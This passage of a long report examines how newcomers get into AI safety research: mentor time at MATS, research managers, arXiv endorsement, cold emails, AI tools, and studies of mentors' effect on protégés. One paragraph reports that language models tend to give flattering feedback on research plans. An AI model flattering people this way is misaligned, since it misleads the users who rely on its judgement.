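Defenders of the field can point out that for years almost nobody else wanted to do this work. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics considered alignment research very fringe. Saphra compares academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. American federal agencies had little interest in funding the research, so its supporters had to find their own donors and train their own students.

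They also needed some shared premises, because researchers who have to argue in every paper that advanced AI could be dangerous make little progress on what to do about it. And they had reason to avoid ordinary peer review. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in a field where new models keep appearing. The reviews are also often poor. Overworked academics have handed so much reviewing to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has issued a statement condemning the practice.

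These are good reasons for starting separate institutions, but they have weakened with time. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in academia, and applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. Some of the reasons for staying apart were unrelated to hostility or speed. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing in the usual places. One was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

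Another option is to keep the separate institutions but make their claims easier for outsiders to check. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a code of eight principles for research on whether systems are safe, including independent verification and a structured account of uncertainty. Reviewers would score papers against each principle. Authors could withhold dangerous or commercially confidential details according to a four-level scale, so that withholding one detail would not excuse withholding everything. The code draws on the sociologist Robert Merton's ideal that the method behind a finding should count for more than the authority of the person who reports it.

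Navaie examined current practice in ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that do could be as high as 28%, and only one person classified the papers. The standard is also hard for new papers to meet, because independent replications usually come after publication. In a separate exercise with eight papers, scorers applying the eight principles agreed well (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the code is usable, but it is not yet known whether it makes research more reliable.

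Such norms would let a senior researcher check a newcomer's result without first deciding whether to trust the newcomer, and replications would give beginners well-defined work that the field needs. But the norms would also make a first paper slower and more expensive to produce, which matters most to someone without a supervisor or a salary.

### Publishing first and asking later

People who favour public work offer a way round Altair's problem, because a newcomer who has published a sound result has already done some of the vetting for him. But the newcomer still has to find a problem worth solving, which is usually the first thing a mentor provides. Published lists of open problems can partly replace that help.

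Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, offers such a list to mathematicians and says openly that he wants to recruit them. He arranges it by mathematical field, explains why each topic matters for safety, and ends each section with at least one open problem that requires no experience in AI safety. He invites readers to submit solutions and corrections to a public repository, which holds the full context. They can also propose new problems and research agendas there, so they need not accept his view of what matters.

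His first problem concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Two such programs do cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other, because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Under this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. Here P is the statement that both programs cooperate.

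Real programs cannot search for proofs forever, so Levine asks how long the search has to be. If the system proves the conditional statement in *k* symbols, what is the smallest *F*(*k*, |P|) such that it can always prove P in at most *F*(*k*, |P|) symbols? Here |P| is the length of P. As a modest start, he proposes writing a limited proof search for two particular programs and recording the shortest search at which they cooperate. A logician can therefore begin without asking anyone what the question means, why it matters or what would count as an answer.

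Mathematics suits this approach unusually well, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, and software can sometimes check the proof. Readers of an experiment on a language model, by contrast, have to trust the data and the many small choices behind them. Even in mathematics, someone must decide whether a correct answer is useful for safety. Levine observes that many safety researchers find the properties his programme deals with important but incomplete.

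Open-source groups, which develop software in public, give engineers a similar opening. They typically publish a list of faults and missing features. A stranger can fix a fault or add a feature and send in the change, and a maintainer reads it, runs the tests and accepts or rejects it. The maintainer is still a gatekeeper, but judges a few lines of code, which takes far less time than judging a person. After a dozen changes, the newcomer has a public record, and a maintainer knows their work.

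Forums let newcomers try out arguments instead of code. Transformer credits LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, with quick, detailed discussions that are rare in academic venues. To join the Alignment Forum, an author needs "significant trust" from existing members, which, according to the site, people can earn by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. A professional job in alignment is not enough. An unknown writer can therefore get in ahead of an employed researcher, but only if members like the writer's posts. The same posts may count against the writer in academia, since Krueger warns that some established academics consider LessWrong's users confident and ignorant.

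Prize competitions involve a similar trade-off. Ahmed and colleagues see them as a way for the community to spread its ideas, and the competitions also give newcomers a chance to win attention without a reference. They can do both because the sponsor chooses the question but not who answers it.

Well-documented cases of outsiders entering AI safety through public work, with no programme, introduction or earlier contact, are hard to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky comes closest. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and many prominent researchers say that his online writings, including a long Harry Potter fan fiction, helped to bring them into the field. But he was helping to create the field, so there were few established researchers for him to persuade. More ordinary successes may go unrecorded, because nobody keeps a list of people who got a job after a good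 forum post, as fellowships do of their fellows. Many people who write good posts also go on to join fellowships.

### What it costs to work alone

Computing is the most obvious expense. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and the best models are closed to everyone except their developers. Few newcomers want to train a frontier model, but even studying smaller models costs money, and someone working alone has no fellowship to pay for it. Public work is therefore most open to people whose research needs little computing, such as mathematicians. Joining an AI company doesn't always help, as some employees report having little more access than academics.

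Newcomers who work alone also go without a stipend, which at MATS works out at $1,600 to $1,920 a week. Unpaid work favours people with savings, undemanding jobs or supportive families. But independent work can still be useful after a rejection. The hours yeedrag spent applying to MATS produced little that anyone else could use, while a paper stays public and can support later applications, regardless of how well a publication record predicts good research.

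Missing feedback may do more harm than either. A mentor can stop a bad project in its second week. Someone working alone may discover the fault only after publication, or never, because strangers who find a paper weak usually stop reading. Conferences provide written reviews, but these arrive months later, too late to help with the choice of problem. Mentors do not always prevent wasted work, however. The complaint about reinvented methods was aimed at interpretability trainees, some of whom presumably had mentors.

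Even posting a paper can require a favour. Machine-learning researchers usually share their work on arXiv, a free repository that does not require peer review. Until 21 January 2026, a first-time author could qualify to post there with an email address from a recognised university or research institution, but that address is no longer enough by itself.

*Math Endorsement*, arXiv's page of rules for mathematicians, describes two ways authors can now qualify to post. They may be endorsed automatically if they have an institutional email address and have claimed an earlier arXiv paper that a co-author submitted. Otherwise, an established arXiv author must endorse them. Authors need endorsement for their first paper and for their first in each new category. A mathematician who takes up Levine's invitation may therefore need an endorser to post under artificial intelligence, even after years of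 posting algebra papers. An author who already posts in logic could post a pure logic result there without a new endorsement.

A productive doctoral student could qualify as an endorser. According to *How do I become an endorser?*, people typically qualify if they have an endorsement in the subject area themselves and two to five papers there, first posted between three months and five years ago. Endorsers have to check only that a paper suits the category and that its author knows the basics of the field, not that the results are correct. Needing an endorsement is therefore a small obstacle for most people at a university.

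The endorsement requirement is a larger obstacle for someone who knows no researchers. arXiv recommends an endorser whom the author knows personally. Failing that, it suggests writing to people who have published related papers, though it discourages emailing many of them. One newcomer with two papers accepted for a programme at a major AI conference still had to appeal to strangers on a web forum. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher reports that arXiv's support staff said they could not make exceptions after the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. The letter proposes that arXiv accept such papers provisionally and review them itself. It gives only the researcher's side of the dispute.

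arXiv's staff have their own shortage of time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice as many as in September 2024, and almost 9,000 support tickets arising from them. She attributes part of the growth to AI tools that make some kinds of research faster and easier. On 1 October arXiv began limiting how often anyone may submit, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Lemire (2026), in *Research paper overload*, gives the limit as two papers a month.

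Few people writing their first paper will reach that limit, but the growing number of manuscripts that led to it affects them all. When AI tools can quickly produce a competent-looking manuscript, readers can infer less from it about the sender's ability. A senior researcher with more papers than they can read then has the same reason as Altair to start with authors they know.

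## How much time senior researchers have for newcomers

Reading strangers' papers takes time from a senior researcher's own work, and mentoring takes far more. When MATS surveyed its mentors in winter 2023–24, 95% said they would have taken time for one more fellow from their own projects, and 20% said they would have taken it from their other fellows.

But money determined the size of that cohort. MATS could not afford all the fellows its mentors wanted, so its executives had to choose between, for instance, an eighth fellow for an experienced mentor and a first fellow for a new one. Most mentors got fewer fellows than the maximum they had requested. MATS had already cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which let it admit about 18 more people, over a quarter of the final 63.

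In the same evaluation, MATS nevertheless says that mentor time is its limiting constraint, and that it would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admit a weak one. The two statements can both be true if these mentors had more hours to give but each hour took time away from their research. The survey covers only people who had agreed to mentor, and those who refused presumably had less time or valued it more.

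Newcomers leave some of the time senior researchers offer them unused. Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher, mentors at both MATS and Astra. In a comment on his guide *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, one of his Astra fellows wrote that Perez's collaborators "routinely underbook meetings" with him.

### Applications, reviews and email

Mentors spend time choosing fellows before they start mentoring them. MATS had 429 applicants in winter 2023–24 and wanted to give everyone applying to its experimental streams a coding test run by an outside company. It could afford tests for only 20 to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read every application to decide who should take one. One mentor, who was friends with an applicant, scored everybody on a spreadsheet to keep the decision fair. The mentor later called the process "kind of a pain" and doubted that it had helped much.

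Neel Nanda deliberately makes selection even more laborious because he wants to find people who have promise but few credentials. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* (2025), he asks applicants to spend 12 to 20 hours on a research problem and write up what they learned. About 32 of them then join a five-week online phase, which ends with a two-week project in pairs, and about eight go on to write papers under his supervision. This process leaves him with many research reports to judge while he also runs a team at Google DeepMind.

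The reviewing workload is growing too, at least in science generally. According to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026), applications to 12 research funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and 2025. Bids for the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships rose by 142%. The timing suggests that AI tools contributed, though researchers may also apply more often when money is tight. Senior researchers also spend time on management, hiring and questions from policymakers, but they rarely publish how they divide their week.

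Andrew Critch, who has worked on AI safety since the field was much smaller, once answered nearly everyone who asked how to get into it, often with many hours of conversation. He explains in *Leveraging academia* that he can no longer do this. He now apologetically sends people his *FAQ*, a web page of standard answers. *How to do a PhD in AI safety* was also written because requests for advice were growing while its author had less time to answer them. A guide can reach more readers without taking more of its author's time, but it can't provide feedback on their drafts.

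Nanda told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that he glances at unsolicited emails and quite often replies if he can do it within a minute, but sets a high bar for anything longer. He said he usually tells people who ask him to mentor them to apply through MATS.

Refusals are common outside AI safety as well. Anne-Wil Harzing, a management scholar, usually declines unsolicited requests for academic favours politely and points people to material on her website. In *Academic etiquette & service in the age of GenAI*, she says she would ask such favours only of people she had known for several years, or when she could show that they would benefit too. Newcomers to any field have few such people to ask.

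### How to write to a busy researcher

AI safety has friendlier norms, and some people in the field have written them down. Nanda and Jemima (2025) wrote *Advice for Sending Cold Messages to Busy People at EAG* for people attending Effective Altruism Global, a conference series where they say messaging strangers is normal. They assume that a busy recipient is trying to guess how much good a conversation would do. They therefore recommend giving a sentence or two of background, one to three pieces of evidence that the sender shows promise, and the help the sender wants, then ending with a concrete question. If it isn't obvious why this particular recipient should help, they recommend explaining that too.

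In one of their invented examples, a student has replicated a paper on how language models refuse requests, links to the results, and asks which of two techniques would suit the next project. The recipient can check the work and quickly tell whether the question is worth half an hour. A short conversation helped Jemima at her first conference, when she was an undergraduate planning to study in China. An expert on China and covid gave her advice that led her to apply to Taiwan instead, and China stayed closed that year.

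Nanda gives similar advice on email, but also suggests contacting people who have more time. Newcomers tend to write to the head of a team or a famous professor, who gets the most email and has the least time. He recommends instead the first author of a paper, who usually did most of the work on it, or someone who joined his team in the last six months, because such people can often mentor a beginner well. He also tells senders to be open about their achievements, and finds a useful contribution to a software library more interesting than membership of a well-known group.

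Newcomers' effort seems to matter a lot. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that very thoughtful cold emails can be surprisingly effective, while average ones do little. For newcomers who get a call, *Things that make me enjoy giving career advice* recommends explaining the context at the start of it. Two equally careful senders may still have different chances of getting a reply.

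AI tools have made it easy to write emails that look careful. Muhammad Hamid Zaman, a professor at Boston University, reports that nearly all the emails he now gets from prospective students in Pakistan and nearby countries are uncannily alike, and concludes that most of them come from generative AI (*Bad advice to aspiring students*, 2026). In *How to Email a Professor and Actually Get a Response*, a computer science professor describes getting hundreds of emails from students, many so heavily edited by ChatGPT that the student's own ideas have disappeared.

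Neither professor describes AI safety in particular, but the same problem arises there. A polished paragraph about the recipient's latest paper, like a polished manuscript, now shows little about its sender. A replication with public code still takes some work, and so does a question the recipient has not heard before. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* sets a stricter norm for people who believe they have made a discovery with an AI model's help. It asks them to have a language model evaluate the idea and to run an experiment that could prove it wrong before they write the shortest version they can and ask other people to look.

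MATS has responded by banning AI-written text from its applications unless a particular form or test allows it. In his 2025 call, Nanda instead urged applicants to use AI because he wanted to see how they would really work, but he said he would reject anything that read like AI-generated filler.

### Mentors per fellow and hours per fellow

In winter 2023–24, MATS had 20 mentors for its 63 fellows, or about three fellows to each mentor. (Its evaluation elsewhere names 23 mentors.) For summer 2026, MATS planned 100 mentors for 120 fellows, or 1.2 fellows each. This change does not necessarily mean that a fellow now gets more than twice as much of a mentor's time.

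The ratio of mentors to fellows doesn't show how much senior time each fellow gets, because mentors increasingly share fellows. In the large shared stream, co-mentors join a project's primary mentor at meetings as needed. If three mentors meet one fellow for an hour, the programme uses three hours of senior time and the fellow gets one hour of meetings, though probably a better one. Some of the 100 mentors may also give much less time than a mentor who supervises a project alone.

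Group meetings give each fellow more time with a mentor for the same number of the mentor's hours. Nanda's eight fellows work in pairs, and each pair meets him for an hour and a half every week, which takes six hours of his time. His fellows therefore have more scheduled time than the one hour a week that MATS tells everyone to expect, even though he has far more fellows per mentor than the 2026 average. A MATS stream on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how agents reason and choose, by default gives each fellow an hour alone with the mentor and a two-hour group meeting.

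The only direct figures for hours come from the fellows' own reports. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them. The average was three hours because some mentors spent much more. One fellow's mentor read updates daily and sent ideas several times a week. Another fellow, who worked remotely, met their mentor once a week for 20 to 30 minutes towards the end, mostly to report progress. The figure for summer 2026 is the stated minimum, so it doesn't show how much time the typical fellow got.

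MATS went from 20 mentors to 100 in two and a half years. Training that many from scratch would have been very hard, so most of the new mentors were presumably already doing research when MATS persuaded them to supervise. Sixteen of the 23 mentors named for winter 2023–24 were also new to the programme. A field can grow quickly this way as long as it has willing researchers who have not yet mentored.

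### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme has ten mentors who can each give four hours a week, and that every fellow needs two hours. The programme can take

10 × 4 ÷ 2 = 20 fellows.

Now suppose that research managers take over half of what each fellow needs. A fellow then uses one hour of a mentor's time, and the programme can take

10 × 4 ÷ 1 = 40 fellows.

The research managers have to supply the other 40 hours. If each can spend 20 hours a week with fellows, two managers are enough to double the size of the programme without adding mentors.

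Critch proposed a more extreme version of this division. He guessed that a typical prospective researcher, such as a new graduate student at a top university, might need 100 hours of guidance, of which perhaps only ten had to come from someone already in AI safety. Researchers in computing, mathematics, economics or neuroscience could supply the other 90. If he is right, the same number of senior hours could support ten times as many newcomers, though he calls the figures a gross oversimplification. *Notes (from a very jr researcher) on alignment training pipeline* reports the opposite view from a senior researcher, who said that people can learn the work only through one-to-one time with someone more experienced, which would leave the bottleneck in place.

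### What research managers can take over

Research management at MATS began as a trial with Perez's fellows in autumn 2023. Before that, MATS had offered fellows optional coaching, mostly on planning and productivity, from staff who did not usually talk to the mentors. In the summer 2023 programme, 49 of 60 fellows used this coaching, for an average of 3.4 hours in total. Mentors at the time often had only an hour or two a week for technical discussion, which left plenty for someone else to do.

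In the trial, a staff member met each of Perez's fellows every week and asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power it needed and whether the fellow had any feedback for Perez. Perez received the answers in a weekly report, which he said provided almost all the value of his own check-ins. MATS extended the system to most of the next cohort.

That cohort's survey suggests that research management fell far short of taking over half of a mentor's work. The median mentor estimated that it had given them four extra productive hours over the ten weeks, and the average was about nine. A mentor with three fellows who each need two hours a week would spend 60 hours on them in that time, so the saving is between 7 and 15%. If research managers in the worked example took over a tenth of each fellow's needs, the programme could take 22 fellows rather than 40. The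 survey figures are mentors' guesses about their own productivity, which is not quite the same as hours of mentoring saved, but they would have to be far too low for the true share to be one half.

Fellows gained more than mentors, with a median of ten productive hours and an average of 21, probably because research managers mostly did things nobody had been doing. When MATS asked mentors whether they would have given the extra time themselves, 57% said they probably would not have. Research managers therefore improved existing places but freed rather little senior time to create new ones. They sometimes even add to the mentor's load. One mentor switched from group to individual meetings after fellows told their research manager they would prefer it.

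Research managers also hear things that mentors don't, because mentors help decide who continues in the programme and fellows therefore have a reason to hide difficulties from them. One mentor could deal with small problems and dissatisfactions at the next meeting because the research manager had noticed them first. Research managers also helped fellows write reports, apply for grants, settle team conflicts and, in one case, set up cloud computing. The Existential Risk Alliance divided the work similarly in its 2023 fellowship, with mentors providing subject expertise while research managers oversaw projects and helped fellows develop professionally. After its spring 2024 extension, MATS planned to give research managers more time for career coaching, project management and help with papers.

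Judging the research is harder to delegate. Nanda says his main job as a supervisor is to lend fellows his research taste while they develop their own. This judgement takes years to acquire, because researchers are slow to find out whether they chose well, but it takes very little time to use. An hour and a half a week can therefore be enough to steer a paper, and a research manager who lacks that judgement can't make up for it by working more hours. In the MATS survey, 40% of the mentors who had research managers thought the managers could do with more research experience, but most people with that experience could be mentors themselves.

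Other fellows provide some of the help that senior researchers don't have time to give. In the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, 38% of fellows chose mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme, and half of the rest chose their peers. Colleagues of about the same level can find a bug or read a draft, and each new fellow adds to the help available.

### The years before a fellow can mentor

A programme that trains its own future mentors can eventually escape the limit in the worked example, but only after a delay. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it starts with ten mentors and runs one cohort a year. A tenth of each cohort later become mentors, and nobody leaves. If each mentor takes *k* fellows and a fellow needs *D* years before mentoring, the number of mentors in year *t* is

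*M*(*t*) = *M*(*t* − 1) + 0.1 × *k* × *M*(*t* − *D*).

No new mentors emerge in the first *D* years, however good the training is. The table shows the number of mentors after eight years.

| Fellows per mentor | Four years before mentoring | Two years before mentoring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 31 |
| 4 | 32 | 69 |

Halving the delay speeds up growth in the number of mentors almost as much as doubling the number of fellows each mentor takes. A programme with a four-year delay and two fellows per mentor would take eight years to double its number of mentors, while applications to MATS were growing 80% a year, according to Kidd's figures.

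The length of the delay depends on what the mentor has to do. Perez thinks most people can do well on his criteria for a strong research collaborator after 6 to 18 months of trying, though he met some of them himself only recently, after five years. SPAR has a lower bar for mentors and lets even junior graduate students lead a project close to their own research, though they may not yet be able to set a new research direction.

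Nanda's own career suggests that people who join a new area can become mentors quickly. By September 2025, aged 26, he had worked in interpretability for about four years and mentored around 50 people. He attributes much of this to luck, because anyone who joins a tiny, fast-growing field soon becomes one of its most experienced members. Arthur Conmy, one of his former fellows, now leads a team under him at Google DeepMind. Conmy also has his own MATS stream, for which he interviews people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda has no room for. People who enter now will have many more researchers ahead of them, so they may take longer to become mentors.

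### What AI tools change

AI tools might also save senior researchers time by answering questions that newcomers now bring to mentors. Nanda strongly recommends using them. Newcomers can give a language model a paper, ask it for exercises, and explain the paper back in their own words to find out what they missed. They can also ask for criticism of a research plan. Models' feedback tends to be flattering, so he tells people to pretend that somebody else wrote the work and ask for a harsh review. He then checks important answers for mistakes with a model from a second company, though this sometimes flags things that were right.

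He has also prepared a file of key papers, tutorials and source code that applicants can load into Google's Gemini. The file is similar to Critch's page of standard answers, but applicants can also ask Gemini about their own projects.

Nanda draws on his own experience and that of people he works with, and he does not report whether fellows who use AI need fewer hours from him. In 2025 he considered the models quite bad at expert-level work but good at junior-level work, and they have improved a great deal since. A model that can competently critique a research plan would save mentors more time than one that explains papers. But if AI lets a fellow run three experiments in the time one used to take, the mentor has three results to judge and may not save any time.

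Some teams at AI companies told Teichman, for his MATS study, that how they worked had completely changed in three years and that AI agents were starting to build entire features on their own. Experienced engineers got much more out of these tools because they noticed badly designed code and told the agent how to fix it. Junior engineers often accepted what the agent produced, and somebody later had to rewrite the resulting "spaghetti code". In teams like these, AI moves work from junior engineers to the senior ones who check it.

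Within two to five years, the organisations expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people with the research taste and strategic judgement to direct AI systems. Most of the technical organisations expected researchers who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over the daily running of experiments. These forecasts come from a small group of employers in late 2025, and employers could instead use better tools to attempt more research with the same number of juniors.

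If the forecasts are right, demand for mentors may fall because fewer newcomers get in. The supply of mentors would then fall too, after a delay. Today's senior engineers learned to recognise bad code over years of writing and repairing it, and Nanda still advises people learning to program to write the code themselves and use AI only as a tutor.

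## Whether good mentors make successful scientists or attract them

The anatomist Giuseppe Levi trained three people who later won Nobel Prizes: Salvador Luria, Renato Dulbecco and Rita Levi-Montalcini. He may have taught them unusually well, or helped them get opportunities, or he may have had three exceptional students. The same uncertainty applies to any AI safety mentor whose former fellows do well.

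### Teaching, sponsorship and selection

Teaching makes a student better at research, including by passing on research taste and tacit knowledge that papers leave out. Sponsorship changes how other people treat the student, for example through a reference, an introduction or a famous co-author's name. Selection means that able students seek out eminent mentors, who can take the best of them, so these students would do well even without the mentors' help.

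If teaching matters most, training more mentors should produce more good research. Sponsorship largely decides which of several qualified people gets a job, so one newcomer's gain may be another's loss, although a trustworthy reference also helps the employer. If good mentors only attract people who would have succeeded anyway, senior researchers could stop supervising and lose only what they learn from it about whom to hire.

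To see why the causes are hard to separate, let *Y*₁ be a student's later success with an eminent mentor and *Y*₀ the same student's success with an ordinary one. The difference in average success between the two mentors' students is then

(average of *Y*₁ − *Y*₀ among the eminent mentors' students) + (difference in average *Y*₀ between the two groups of students).

The first term is what eminent mentors add, and the second is selection. Nobody can observe *Y*₀ for a student who had an eminent mentor, so researchers have to estimate it from other people. Randomly assigning students to mentors would make the second term zero on average. The first term would still combine the effects of teaching and sponsorship, because the person who teaches a student usually writes the references too.

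One way to investigate whether good mentors make successful scientists or attract them is to ask scientists what they gained from each mentor. Setiono, Ho and Lambert (2026), in *How Mentoring Networks Shape Early-Career Grant Success*, studied holders of career development awards from the US National Institutes of Health. These scientists associated publications and grants with their research mentors, but more often associated career and personal benefits with people who acted as coaches, connectors or sponsors. This suggests that newcomers don't need to get everything from one senior researcher. However, the scientists were reporting on their own careers, and all had already won a competitive award.

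### How closely students' success follows their mentors'

Sun, Caccioli and colleagues (2023), in *The academic Great Gatsby Curve*, measured the overall association between mentors' and mentees' citations in 22 disciplines. They used the Academic Family Tree, an online database in which volunteers record who trained whom, with data on 245,506 mentoring relationships among 304,395 authors. For each relationship that ended between 2000 and 2013, they added up the citations to the mentor's papers from the five years before it ended and to the mentee's papers from the five years after. They then ranked mentors and mentees within their disciplines and calculated the correlation between the ranks, which would be 1 if the mentees came in exactly the same order as their mentors.

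The correlation between mentors' and mentees' ranks was positive and rose over the period. It was strongest for graduate students and weakest for research assistants and collaborators. The paper's title refers to a pattern in economics, where parents' incomes predict their children's more closely in places with greater inequality. Sun and colleagues found that mentees' ranks similarly followed their mentors' more closely in disciplines where a few authors received most of the citations (a correlation of 0.61). Philosophy had a high concentration of citations and a strong link between mentors' and mentees' ranks, while microbiology was low on both measures.

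The researchers conclude that academia has become less open. But according to Times Higher Education's *Junior researchers ‘cited more if PhD supervisor is well known’* (2024), which covers the journal version, they acknowledge that successful mentors may be choosier about mentees, and mentees about mentors. If the best students have become better at finding the best mentors, the correlation between mentors' and mentees' success would also rise.

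A similar correlation between AI safety mentors and their fellows would therefore be weak evidence about teaching, especially at MATS, where mentors rank the applicants they want. A fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks may also be more like a research assistantship than a doctorate, in which case the weaker correlations are more relevant.

### Comparing mentors with equal records

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to remove the effect of selection by comparing mentors who would have looked the same to a prospective student. They followed 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published nearly 1.2 million papers between 1960 and 2017. They identified most pairs of mentors and protégés from doctoral dissertations, which name the supervisor.

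Ma and colleagues grouped mentors who matched on 11 attributes, including discipline, gender, university rank, and numbers of papers, citations, co-authors and students. In each group, one mentor later won a scientific prize. Prizewinning research comes before the prize, so this mentor already had an ability that the public record did not yet show. They counted only the prizewinner's protégés who graduated before the award. They reasoned that mentors with equal reputations attract equally able students, so any later difference between the students should come from the mentor.

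Several checks supported the matching. The two sets of protégés got first jobs at universities of almost identical rank. Of the future prizewinners' protégés, 5.1%, 64.5% and 30.4% went to the three ranks of university, compared with 5.3%, 64.8% and 29.9% of the others. The two sets also went on to advise similar numbers of students, and IQ scores that the researchers obtained from Mensa for a sample did not differ significantly.

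The protégés' later careers did differ. The table shows how many times as likely the protégés of future prizewinners were to succeed as the other protégés. The right-hand column instead gives odds ratios from a regression that adjusts for other differences between the protégés and between their mentors.

| Protégé's later success | Raw comparison | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 |
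| Joined the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Did both and ranked in the top 25% of the field for citations | 5.4 | 1.5 |

Even the adjusted figures are large, but they could be too low or too high. The regression adjusts for the protégés' own citations and co-authors, which good mentoring may have improved, so it could understate the mentor's effect. It could also overstate the effect if the students differed in ways that nobody measured, and first jobs and IQ scores would not necessarily reveal such differences. A mentor who is good at spotting important problems may also be good at spotting promising students, and a student who visits several laboratories can notice things about a mentor that citation counts don't reflect.

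The protégés' early careers add to this doubt. For about ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' protégés averaged 28 citations a year, compared with 37 for the other protégés, whom they then overtook. Brian Uzzi, one of the researchers, suggests in Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020) that solid, uncontroversial work is easier to publish, while the value of more controversial work takes time to emerge. Ma and colleagues consider their comparison conservative because the other protégés had this head start. But students who choose a mentor with unusual ideas may already prefer riskier problems, which would produce the same slow start and strong finish without any teaching.

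Sponsorship could also explain part of the result. Ma and colleagues excluded citations to papers that protégés wrote with their mentors. They also repeated the raw comparison with protégés who had graduated at least ten years before the prize, and the ratios hardly changed. But a mentor who has won a prize can still nominate a former student many years later, and existing members of the National Academy elect new ones. The researchers think mentors passed on tacit knowledge, such as how to choose problems and present results, though they did not measure it. Uzzi adds that people pass on such knowledge most fully in person. If he is right, fellows in a remote programme such as SPAR would miss some of it, but the researchers did not compare remote with in-person mentoring.

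If the same delay occurs in AI safety, fellows' early papers may be a poor guide to which mentors are best. MATS is too young for any of its alumni to have reached the ten-year mark. People who expect very powerful AI soon may not care about results that take a decade to appear, and may reasonably prefer mentors whose fellows produce something useful within a year.

In the same regression, protégés did worse if their mentor had more students, or if they were among the mentor's later graduates. Ma and colleagues attribute this to divided attention. Mentors who take more fellows may therefore help each of them less, although doctoral supervisors with many students may differ from other supervisors in other ways.

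### How far to move from the mentor's work

The most successful protégés in this study worked on topics their mentors had not studied, and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentors. Mentors may not recognise this kind of success. Ma and colleagues cite a 1981 study in which 62 highly productive mentors named their most successful protégés, and overwhelmingly chose those whose careers were "essentially identical to their own". Judging protégés this way would also encourage the narrowing that critics describe when they call AI safety insular.

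Moving as far away as possible may not be best, however. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Exaptation*, a preprint, used about half a million mentoring records from chemistry, neuroscience and physics. For each pair, they drew a network of the mentor's and mentee's papers and linked two papers whenever a later paper cited both. Clusters in the network represented topics. The average number of links separating the mentor's papers from the mentee's gave the distance between their research, *L*. In all three fields, the mentee's total citations followed a curve of the form

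citations = *a* + *bL* − *cL*²,

with *b* and *c* positive. Such a curve rises to a peak at *L* = *b*/2*c* and then falls, so mentees did best at a moderate distance. Ma and colleagues fitted only a straight-line relationship between topic difference and the log odds of success, which cannot have a peak, so the two results are compatible.

The most-cited fifth of mentees usually combined some of their mentor's topics with new ones. A mentor's secondary topics seem to have been a particularly good place to start. About 37% of all mentees earned more citations than their mentors in the mentor's secondary topics but not in the main ones. Only 3% of mentees in chemistry and neuroscience, and 6% in physics, earned more citations than their mentors in the main topics.

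In chemistry and neuroscience, mentees who wrote more papers with their mentor in their first five years had greater impact over their careers, but writing more joint papers after that was associated with lower impact. In physics, even early joint papers were associated with lower impact. Mentees who shared more collaborators with their mentor had greater impact in all three fields, which could reflect sponsorship as well as learning from more people.

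This pattern is reassuring about fellowships in which newcomers start on a mentor's project, provided they later move on. But Xing and colleagues studied only scientists with at least 20 papers, and their regressions included only mentees whose careers had lasted at least 30 years, so they could not see who gave up along the way. Talent may also explain the independence, since a better researcher can leave a mentor's topic at less risk.

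In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied 18,856 life scientists who had trained under a doctoral mentor and then a postdoctoral one, including those who later left academia. They counted scientists as successful if they went on to train someone themselves, which about 60% had not done. Scientists were more likely to succeed if their two mentors worked on dissimilar subjects and their own early work resembled that of both. The odds that a protégé would continue in academia were 8.9% higher for each additional person their postdoctoral mentor trained per decade.

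Postdoctoral mentors appeared to matter more than doctoral ones. Liénard and colleagues considered whether ambitious scientists had simply moved from a less prolific mentor to a more prolific one, but found that such a move predicted nothing further. Postdoctoral mentors may still appear to matter more because they choose better, since they can see several years of a candidate's work, whereas doctoral supervisors have much less to go on.

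*A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) studied over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and neighbouring parts of physics and chemistry. Those with several doctoral supervisors later had more students of their own than those with one. Combining supervisors with different expertise also carried risk, as their students were more likely to train many people but also more likely to train nobody.

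Training others is an appealing measure of success for AI safety, which is short of mentors, but it would count as failures researchers who do excellent work at a company and never supervise anyone. The agreement between these studies is also weaker evidence than their combined size suggests. Sun, Liénard, Xing and their colleagues all relied on the Academic Family Tree, Ma and colleagues used it to supplement their dissertation records, and three researchers from the earlier teams also worked on the *Exaptation* preprint.

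### Publishing beside an experienced author

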